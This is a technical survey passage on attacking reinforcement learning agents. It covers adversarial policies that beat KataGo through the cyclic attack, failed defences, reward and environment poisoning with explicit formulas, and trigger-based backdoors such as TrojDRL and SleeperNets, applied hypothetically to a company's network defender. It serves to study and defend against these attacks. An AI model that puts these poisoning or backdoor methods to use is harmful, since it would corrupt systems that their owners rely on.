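Unlike altered surroundings, such as a rearranged kitchen, an opponent can watch what the victim does and respond on every turn. Gleave and colleagues developed this kind of attack in 2020 with an opponent they called an adversarial policy. It cannot directly change the victim's observations or software, and can only act in the shared environment as any other player could.

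As with false observations, the attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find actions that defeat it. Leading the victim into states where it plays badly may be much easier than winning by playing the game well.

Gleave and colleagues tested hostile opponents against simulated humanoid robots in contests such as blocking a runner. The attackers often fell to the ground in strange postures, and the victims lost their balance or failed to score. The victims did better when the researchers hid the attackers' postures from them. The attackers were therefore winning more by affecting what the victims saw than by physically getting in their way.

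An attacker with access to the victim's predictions can look for states where the victim is likely to fail, without any training. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies this to models trained to continue records of board games. One of its attacks picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. An older attack in the same comparison picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which leads the game into unfamiliar positions without directly targeting a mistake.

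Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the humanoid robots were not especially skilled. A better player might not have such weaknesses. Go was a hard test of this idea because Go programs had become far stronger than any human.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

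Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker as follows:

1. They froze a 2022 version of KataGo, so it could not learn from its defeats.
2. The attacker started with a random network and played against the frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. Whenever the attacker's search reached a turn for KataGo, it asked KataGo's network what it would play.
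4. The attacker began against weak early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

Step 3 makes this a grey-box attack. The attacker can query the victim's network but cannot read the weights.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead on points, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 days of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

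They repeated the training against the patched version, and the new attacker found a more serious exploit, now called the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring with other stones. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which a novice can learn to do. It plays elsewhere instead, and the attacker captures the entire ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

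At 4,096 visits (positions searched) per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, although with so few games the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is hardly a practical defence.

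If players alternate colours, a perfect player wins at least half of its games against any opponent. By losing 97%, KataGo fell at least 47 percentage points short of that. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo had mainly faced opponents that played the way it did.

The attacker is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat, and it loses heavily when its trick fails. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of recorded games, has a sample against KataGo at 4,096 visits that includes eight wins for the attacker, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and two losses, by 155.5 and 231.5 points on a board with only 361.

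People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against programs including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

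The trained attacker transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, even though it loses to amateurs. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new opponent, so keeping a program's weights secret gives limited protection if a similar program is public.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

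KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This training stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a defended version from May 2023, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested newer versions with more than twice as much of this defensive training. They report that further training raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that went into the defence.

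In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which made KataGo build a larger, longer ring. This attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

They also found an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives explicit input showing which moves the rule forbids, and giving away the stones would not help KataGo even without the rule.

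For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the attacker from the ninth round beat it. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, also beat it, at least when KataGo searched little.

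The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training.

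The full version of the paper, by Tseng and colleagues, gives these results. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train its victim.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
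| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
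| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining cause. The attacker used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer, so the result does not show that attacks need little computing power. Most of that power went into training the original attacker. Retraining it took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

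### What the defences gained

All three defences failed to stop newly trained attackers, but the two that trained KataGo on attacks made it harder to beat. Including attacks in a small share of practice games was enough to stop the original attacker almost completely. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled. The original attacker did not have this difficulty against the undefended KataGo. Someone who can run more search therefore benefits more from these defences.

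KataGo's resistance to attack did not improve steadily with more practice against attacks. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 version lost 27% of games to the attacker trained against it, while the May 2024 version lost 56% to the one trained against it. The two attackers differ, so this does not prove that KataGo got worse. The 27% may reflect a weaker attack, which is a reason to treat every figure in the table as a minimum.

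The nine-round defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits. The process was also slow because finding new attacks took far more computing power than learning to resist them, 18 times as much over the nine rounds.

None of the defended programs learned the general defence against the cyclic attack, which is to capture the stones inside the ring in time. To a human player, the versions of the attack hardly differ. KataGo learned to handle the rings used in its training but still failed on rings of a different size or with a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it on enough different attacks, or by finding a training method that generalises better from a few.

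Some later evidence suggests that the network's design does matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional layers with transformer layers. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on the same million human games and tested both on 24 recorded games of the original cyclic attacker. The mixed network lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. It also played better ordinary Go, winning 61% of games against a set of KataGo versions, compared with 54% for the convolutional network.

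This is a real improvement on a fixed set of positions, achieved without training against the attack. But the early KataGo defences also did very well against the original attacker, then lost to a retrained one. The recorded games can't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained against it.

### Attackers in larger groups

An attacker who controls one agent in a cooperating team can make the team fail just by doing that agent's job badly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier attack on cooperating agents, and its experiments show that a team fails much more often when one member acts at random. To show that an attacker has misled the other agents, researchers must therefore compare the attacker with a member that is useless but not malicious.

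In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the attacker minimises the victim's reward, but only with behaviour that would be the best response to some other policy. This rules out pure sabotage and leaves attacks in which the victim fails to cope with a partner who is behaving sensibly. The neutral-agent study instead examines attackers that belong to neither side and do not need to take over a team member.

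An intruder on the company network is already an opponent of the program defending it, and could train an attack like the one on KataGo by practising against a copy of that program. KataGo's attackers had a free copy and an exact simulator, since the rules of Go fully define the environment. A company's own program would be harder to obtain, but a widely sold security product might not be. The intruder would still need a realistic simulator of the network and its employees. A search method that takes less computation might reduce the practice needed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which looks for many different situations in which a given agent fails, without training an opponent.

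## False rewards and altered dynamics during training

KataGo's attackers practised against a frozen copy of the program. If a program is still learning, an attacker can also change what it learns by falsifying its rewards. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will then find the best policy for the false rewards, which may be terrible for the real ones, and the program keeps that policy after the attacker has gone.

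### Making the worse of two actions look better

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.4, but an attacker wants the program to choose B. Whenever the program tries A, the attacker reports a reward of 0.3. The attacker doesn't change the rewards for B, so B appears better by 0.1.

The program will still try A sometimes, because it has to find out which action is better. Researchers measure how efficiently a program learns this by its regret, the total reward it misses by not always taking the best action. Under the false rewards, each try of A adds 0.1 to the regret. If the regret is 2,000 over a million rounds, the program tries A at most 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 times. The attacker falsifies the reward by 0.7 each time, so the total falsification is at most 14,000, an average of 0.014 per round. In each of the remaining 980,000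 or more rounds, the program loses 0.6 of real reward, for a total loss of at least 588,000.

The average falsification falls as training goes on because the program tries A less often. For many standard algorithms, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 million rounds it would be about 20,000, and the total falsification at most 140,000. The total has grown tenfold, but the average has fallen to 0.0014 a round. An attacker therefore needs less falsification against an efficient learner than against a slow one, because the efficient learner stops trying A sooner.

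The attacker could also get a margin of 0.1 by reporting 1.1 for B and leaving A's reward unchanged. But the program chooses B in at least 980,000 rounds, so the total falsification would be at least 686,000. To keep that total small, the attacker must leave the rewards for B, the target action, unchanged.

Changing each reward by more can also reduce the total falsification. If the attacker reports 0 for A, the margin rises to 0.4. With the same regret, the program tries A at most 5,000 times, and the total falsification is at most 5,000.

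### The smallest change that makes a policy best

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, apply this reasoning to environments with many states. The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the false rewards $\hat R$ closest to the true rewards $R$ that make it the best policy by a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\hat R} \lVert \hat R - R \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger, \hat R) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat R) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

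Here $\rho(\pi, \hat R)$ is the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns under the false rewards. With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100} - 1$ other policies to compare, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state.

If the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone, the best false reward for any other action $a$ in state $s$ is

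$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \left[\frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger_{s \to a}) - \rho(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+$$

The policy $\pi^\dagger_{s \to a}$ follows the target except that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time this policy spends in $s$. Both averages use the true rewards, and the bracket with a plus sign means negative values count as zero. The two-action example has only one state, so $\mu(s) = 1$ and the attacker must lower A's reward by $1 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7$, as before. In a state the program visits a tenth of the time, a false reward has a tenth of the effect on the average, so the attacker must change the reward ten times as much.

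The best attack also depends on how the program learns. Some programs plan from a complete description of the environment, so the attacker makes each change only once and may want to keep the largest one small. Reporting 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B gives B a margin of 0.1 without changing either reward by more than 0.35. But if the program learns round by round, this attack would change the reward by 0.35 in every round.

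Rakhsha and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four states and two actions. Against a planner, attacks that could alter any reward needed smaller changes than attacks that left the rewards for the target actions alone. Against a learner, the total change made by the first kind of attack grew in proportion to time, while the average change made by the second kind fell. The attacker knew the environment exactly but did not know which algorithm the learner used.

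### Following the learner's progress

These attacks always report the same reward for the same action in the same state. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker also watches the program's estimates of future reward and adjusts the reported rewards as those estimates change. The program uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one.

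The attacker may change each reward by at most $\Delta$. Changing every reward by $\Delta$ shifts an estimate by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. By lowering the best action's estimate and raising another's, an attacker can close a gap of at most twice that. The program therefore still learns the correct policy in the long run if

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\left[Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\right]$$

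where $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy and $Q^*$ gives the true values. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a smallest gap of 1, the program is safe from changes below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions clearly beat bad ones. This only helps if the attacker's limit stays fixed when the rewards grow.

They tested their attacks on a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the program should always move right. The attacker wants it to walk left into the wall from the left-most state. In theory, no attack works in the long run if $\Delta$ is below 0.0069, and a fixed attack eventually works if $\Delta$ is above 0.132. The theory doesn't settle what happens between these values, but attacks succeeded in tests with $\Delta$ set to 0.1.

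A fixed attack with a limit of $\Delta = 0.2$ took about 9,430 steps to establish the target policy, while an adaptive attack with a limit of $\Delta = 1$ took about 30. The higher limit favoured the adaptive attack in this comparison. But when both had a limit of 2, the fixed attack's time grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attack's time grew only in proportion to the length. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

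A fixed attack is slow because a program that prefers to move right reaches the left-most state only after a run of random moves. The adaptive attacker can reward the program for moving toward that state. Once the program arrives, the attacker calculates a reward just large enough to make the target action's estimated value the highest. If there are several target states, the attacker starts with the hardest to reach and moves on to easier ones, choosing routes that do not undo what the program has already learned. This attack requires reading the program's table at every step, which few outsiders could do.

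### Attacking a learner the attacker knows nothing about

A dishonest seller can influence an online shop's ranking program with fake purchases and reviews, but probably knows little about the program or the market. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack called U2 for someone in this position. It targets a series of programs that take turns learning in the same environment:

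1. For the first programs, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin toss, 0 or 1, whatever the program does.
2. The attacker records what each action really pays and where it leads.
3. Once the records are good enough, the attacker calculates false rewards that would work in every environment consistent with them, and uses these on all the remaining programs.

The coin tosses make all actions equally good, so the program has to keep trying them all to rule out that one is slightly better. In doing so, it explores the environment for the attacker.

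The first programs do not learn the target policy, so the attack is worthwhile only if many more follow. The number of these early programs grows only with the logarithm of the total, so their share shrinks as the series gets longer. If there were only one ranking program, U2 would have no later ones to attack.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to attack a single program without learning where its actions lead. The attacker penalizes every action except the target heavily enough to outweigh anything the program could gain later. Suppose an episode has ten steps, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target action's reward is 0.5. For a margin of 0.1, the false reward for any other action at the first step is about $0.5 - 0.1 - 9 = -8.6$, where 9 is the most the program could gain in the remaining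 steps. The total amount by which the attacker alters rewards still grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes. But a simple range check would reject −8.6, because no true reward is below 0.

### When a limit on rewards stops the attack

If false rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot make the program learn some target policies. In the two-action example, an attacker could not make B look better than A if B's reward were 0. Rangi and colleagues show that an attack can also fail when the target action's reward is well above 0, because the program may get more reward later by choosing a different action now.

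One example has two states and two steps. In the first state, the target action gives a reward of 0.25 and keeps the program there, while the other action moves it to the second state, where the target action gives 0.6. Following the target policy from the first state therefore yields 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Even if the attacker reports a reward of 0 for the move, going to the second state and taking the target action there yields 0.6, so the program will choose that route.

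The result depends on the rule that the attacker never alters the reward for a target action. If every episode began in the first state, a program following the target policy would never reach the second, so without this rule the attacker could succeed by lowering the 0.6 with little tampering. If episodes can begin in either state, an attacker who lowers the 0.6 has to tamper with the reward again every time one begins in the second.

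An attacker who can change actions as well as rewards does not have this difficulty. Whenever the program deviates from the target action, the attacker replaces its action with the target one and reports a reward of 0. Deviating then leads to the same next state as following the target but earns a lower reward, so the program never gains by it. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works in any environment where the target actions yield rewards above 0 on average, and that the number of changes again grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Replacing actions without falsifying rewards is not always enough, because deviating may then earn the program just as much reward as following the target.

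Manipulating the program's training is useful to an attacker because the program will still follow the bad policy in places where the attacker cannot control its commands. Someone who runs the training simulator could carry out this manipulation.

### A test for whether the attack can work

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when an attacker can poison rewards in linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair is described by a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. Since all actions share the weights $\theta$, an attacker who makes one action look worse may also change how the others look.

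For example, suppose a network defender can respond to an alert by doing nothing, watching the computer closely or isolating it. Its designers give these responses severities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and assume that the reward is a straight-line function of severity. A straight line cannot peak in the middle, so the attacker cannot make close watching look strictly best. But the attacker can easily make doing nothing look best, which may be more harmful, by making the line slope downwards. If the defender instead learned a separate value for each response, the attacker could make any of them look best.

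To test a target policy, the attacker looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the largest possible margin:

$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon$$

subject to three conditions at every step $h$ and in every state $s$ that the target policy visits:

$$Q^\dagger_h(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q^\dagger_h(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

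$$\phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h, \qquad \lVert \theta^\dagger_h \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}$$

The inequality requires the target action's $Q^\dagger$, the expected future reward under the false weights, to exceed that of every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$. The equation keeps the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the reward when the learner takes that action. The limit on $\theta^\dagger$ keeps the false rewards from growing too large. Because this limit involves squares, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

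If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can make the program follow the target in all but a shrinking share of episodes, with an average amount of manipulation that falls towards zero. If it is negative, some alternative looks better whatever the attacker does. If it is exactly zero, as with close watching, the target can at best tie, so an efficient learner need not settle on it. In Rangi and colleagues' example, $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

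Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable only if the attack works against every learner whose average regret falls towards zero. They prove that an environment is not attackable by showing that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists the attack, so a different algorithm in the same environment might still be vulnerable.

They also designed an attack for someone who has to estimate the environment. Under several technical conditions, its total cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, so the average cost per episode still falls, but more slowly. The attack runs its own tests and stops if they fail. A failed test is only weak evidence of safety, since another attack might succeed.

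### From linear theory to neural networks

Because few real tasks are linear, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that made three simulated tasks approximately linear, and ran the attacks on these approximations. The attacks aimed to make the HalfCheetah robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of balancing upright. The researchers collected 100 versions that the quadratic program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and allowed up to 20,000 episodes in each.

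| Task | Vulnerable versions where the victim adopted the target behaviour | Robust versions where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but the attack still succeeded in about a tenth of the versions it labeled "robust". The same task could be robust or vulnerable because training produced different features each time. A "robust" result therefore applies to one set of features and could change if the developer retrains the network.

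According to the paper's conclusion, the test predicts attack success in the original environments. The experiments do not establish this, and the paper's theoretical discussion acknowledges that the guarantee may not hold there. The theory assumes fixed features, but a deep network that learns its features and policy together can change the features in response to false rewards. The results are good evidence that the theory describes approximately linear learners, but they do not show that any deep-learning system is safe.

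### Changing where actions lead

An attacker who can't change the rewards may still be able to change the dynamics during training. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.4, as before, but the attacker can make A sometimes lead to a breakdown. A breakdown gives a reward of −1 for one round, after which the program chooses again. If A leads to a breakdown with probability $q$, always choosing A earns an average of $(1-q)/(1+q)$ per round. To lower this average to 0.3, which is 0.1 below B's reward, the attacker must cause a breakdown about 54% of the times A is chosen.

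If a breakdown gave a reward of 0, the average reward would be $1/(1+q)$, which is never below 0.5. A would then beat B even if A always caused a breakdown, and the attack would fail. More generally, an attacker who changes only the dynamics needs a bad enough state to send the program to. If every state and action gives the same reward, all policies are equally good under any dynamics.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker can succeed by altering the dynamics when the target policy's advantages are large enough. Their attack makes actions outside the target policy lead more often to the state with the worst prospects and leaves the effects of the target actions unchanged. In their four-state simulation, false rewards could give the target policy any margin tested, up to 1, but altered dynamics could not give it a margin above 0.85.

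An attacker may only be able to adjust a few physical settings of a simulator. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, studies attacks on settings such as friction and the slope of the ground. In a small grid with hills, changing the heights taught programs to take the route the attacker chose. An attack developed against one program also worked on others with different learning algorithms. A later version, for an attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment's dynamics, also worked in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

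Xu's defence lets a group of programs share what they have learned about how such environments work. After deployment, a poisoned program uses this knowledge to learn the real dynamics quickly, then practises in its own model of them. The defence recovered good policies in the grid and in CartPole. It assumes that the deployment environment is genuine, so it would not help if the attacker had altered that environment too.

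### Poisoning through another agent's behaviour

An attacker may be able to influence a learner by controlling another agent, the peer, in the same environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack on a victim that is still learning. The attacker leaves the reward function and the environment's dynamics unchanged, but the rewards and transitions the victim experiences depend on what the peer does. The attacker wants to teach the victim a target policy while changing the peer's normal behaviour as little as possible.

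In the simplest example, the peer chooses *a* or *b*. The victim earns 1 for making the same choice, 0 for making the other one and $r$ for doing nothing. The peer normally chooses *a*, so the victim learns to choose *a* too, but the attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer chooses *a* with probability $p$, the victim expects $p$ from *a* and $1-p$ from *b*. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so doing nothing, which earns $r$, can be best by a margin $\varepsilon$ only if $r \ge 0.5 + \varepsilon$. If $r = 0.7$ and the margin is 0.1, the attack works when the peer chooses *a* between 40% and 60% of the time, and 60% is the least noticeable choice. If $r = 0.55$, the attack is impossible at the same margin, but an attacker who could falsify rewards would raise $r$ to 1.1.

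Deciding whether the peer can teach the victim a given policy is NP-hard in general, because the peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and the states it reaches. Mohammadi and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy if the peer does not influence the next state. Their search method therefore treats the time spent in each state as fixed, solves the easy problem, changes the peer's behaviour slightly and recalculates. In one test, the victim managed a warehouse's stock, and the attacker controlled customer demand to try to make the victim always top up to seven items. As the attacker's influence over the peer fell, or as the victim accepted policies further from the best, the attack required larger changes to the peer's behaviour, and eventually the search found no solution.

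An intruder could try to poison our company's network defender in this way if the company retrains it on live experience. Suppose the intruder reinfects a computer as soon as the program has restored it. With the rewards from the start of the report, isolating the computer every turn totals $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, which is still better than the −19 for leaving it infected, so reinfection alone would not teach the program to leave it infected. The intruder would also have to lower the reward for isolation, for example by spreading to other computers each time, which would make the intruder easier to notice.

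### Working back to the true rewards

A program that receives false rewards can sometimes infer what the true ones might have been. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker poisons the rewards before the program plans, and makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that gives the target policy a margin of $\varepsilon$. In the two-action example, this attacker reports 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B.

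The defender sees only these false rewards. But an attacker who wants to change as little as possible stops once the margin reaches $\varepsilon$, so a margin of exactly 0.1 is a possible sign of tampering. The true rewards must then be $0.65 + \alpha$ for A and $0.75 - \alpha$ for B, where $\alpha$ is some number that is at least 0. The defender chooses the policy with the best worst case over all these possibilities:

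$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \text{ consistent with } \hat R}\ \rho(\pi, R)$$

If the program chooses A with probability $p$, its true average reward is $0.75 - 0.1p + \alpha(2p - 1)$. When $p$ is below 0.5, a large enough $\alpha$ could make this arbitrarily low. When $p$ is at least 0.5, the worst case is $\alpha = 0$, which leaves $0.75 - 0.1p$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the program should choose by tossing a coin, which guarantees an average reward of 0.7. With the real rewards of 1 and 0.4, it earns exactly 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 under the attacker's policy.

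Banihashem and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the defended policy always earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the false ones. In a small navigation task, the attacker's policy scored −0.26 and the best possible policy scored 0.45. In a grid task, the scores were −1.75 and −0.70. The defended policy clearly outscored the attacker's in both tasks, as long as the defender's guess at the largest likely margin was high enough. However, if actions strongly affect which states come next, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's.

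The defender's guess about the attacker's margin matters because the defender doesn't know whether an attack has happened. If the attacker uses a margin of 0.3 and the defender suspects at most 0.2, the defence treats the false rewards as true. If there was no attack and the true rewards are 0.65 and 0.75, a defender who suspects one tosses a coin between them and gets an average of 0.7 instead of 0.75. Random errors in the rewards also weaken the defence by hiding the exact margins it looks for.

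A bigger limitation is that the defence works only because this attacker also raised the reward for B. The attacker who falsifies rewards round by round reports 0.3 for A and reports B's reward truthfully. A defender who applied the same worst-case reasoning to that attack would have to allow that A's true reward might be 0.3, and would choose B, as the attacker wants.

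## Poisoned feedback and hidden triggers in trained models

The attacks in the previous section teach a program to behave badly all the time, so a company that tests it before use has a good chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the bad behaviour appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the company network, the trigger might be an odd file name in a computer's log, and the planted behaviour might be to leave that computer alone. An intruder who knew the file name could create a file with that name on every computer they infected.

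In the earlier definition of adversarial shift, the attacker takes the model $f$ as given and looks for a distribution on which it fails. With a backdoor, the attacker manipulates training so that $f$ will fail on a distribution chosen in advance, then causes the shift after deployment by supplying the trigger. The company's test data don't contain the trigger, so even a very large test won't reveal the failure.

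Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the attacker's two aims as

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\ \mathbb{E}\left|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\right|$$

Here $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ is the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ is the poisoned policy and $\pi$ is a normally trained one. The first aim is for the trigger to reliably make $\pi^+$ choose $a^+$. The second is for $\pi^+$ to achieve as high an expected return $V$ as $\pi$ when there is no trigger.

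### Tying an action to a trigger

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. The agents played Atari games, and the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. A malicious simulator could carry out the attack during training. At regular intervals, the attacker added the patch and replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did anything else, but left all other rewards unchanged.

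The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%. The trained agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the patch was present. With the patch, they lost a life in Breakout after about 25 frames, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without it, they lasted 621 to 660 frames on average, compared with 613 for the normal agent, so their normal play did not reveal the backdoor.

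### Why fixed rewards can fail

Fixed false rewards work less well when the target action has serious consequences later. Suppose an attacker wants the trigger to make our network defender leave an infected computer alone. Doing so leads to later rewards worth −10, because the intruder does lasting damage, while isolating the computer leads to later rewards worth +1. If the attacker gives a false reward of +1 for leaving the computer alone and −1 for isolating it, the totals are 1 − 10 = −9 and −1 + 1 = 0, so the program still learns to isolate it.

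The attacker could raise the size of the false rewards above 5.5, which would make leaving the computer alone the better choice. But large rewards give the program a reason to seek out the trigger. If the attacker adds the trigger to 0.5% of steps and gives a reward of 40 for the target action, the average reward per step rises by 0.2. A delivery robot that loses 0.1 for each step would then learn to dawdle, and its poor performance might reveal the attack. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some environments, fixed rewards of any size cannot both teach the target action and preserve normal performance.

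Their own attack, SleeperNets, adapts the false reward to what happens next. On a step with the trigger, it reports

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from the next state. When the program judges an action, it adds the value of the future, $\gamma V(s')$, to the reward. The two cancel and leave 1 for the target action and 0 for the rest. In the example, the attacker reports 1 + 10 = 11 for leaving the computer alone and 0 − 1 = −1 for isolating it. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward on the step before, so that reaching a state with the trigger is worth exactly as much as reaching it without. This removes the reason to dawdle.

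If the attacker knows $V$ exactly and the trigger never occurs naturally, the best policy under these rewards always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and is otherwise the best policy for the real task. In practice the attacker has to estimate $V$. SleeperNets does this after an episode ends, by calculating from the recorded rewards how much reward followed each step. It then changes a few steps before the program learns from them.

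The table compares SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that, like SleeperNets, cannot change the agent's actions. "Normal score" is the agent's score without the trigger, as a share of an unpoisoned agent's score.

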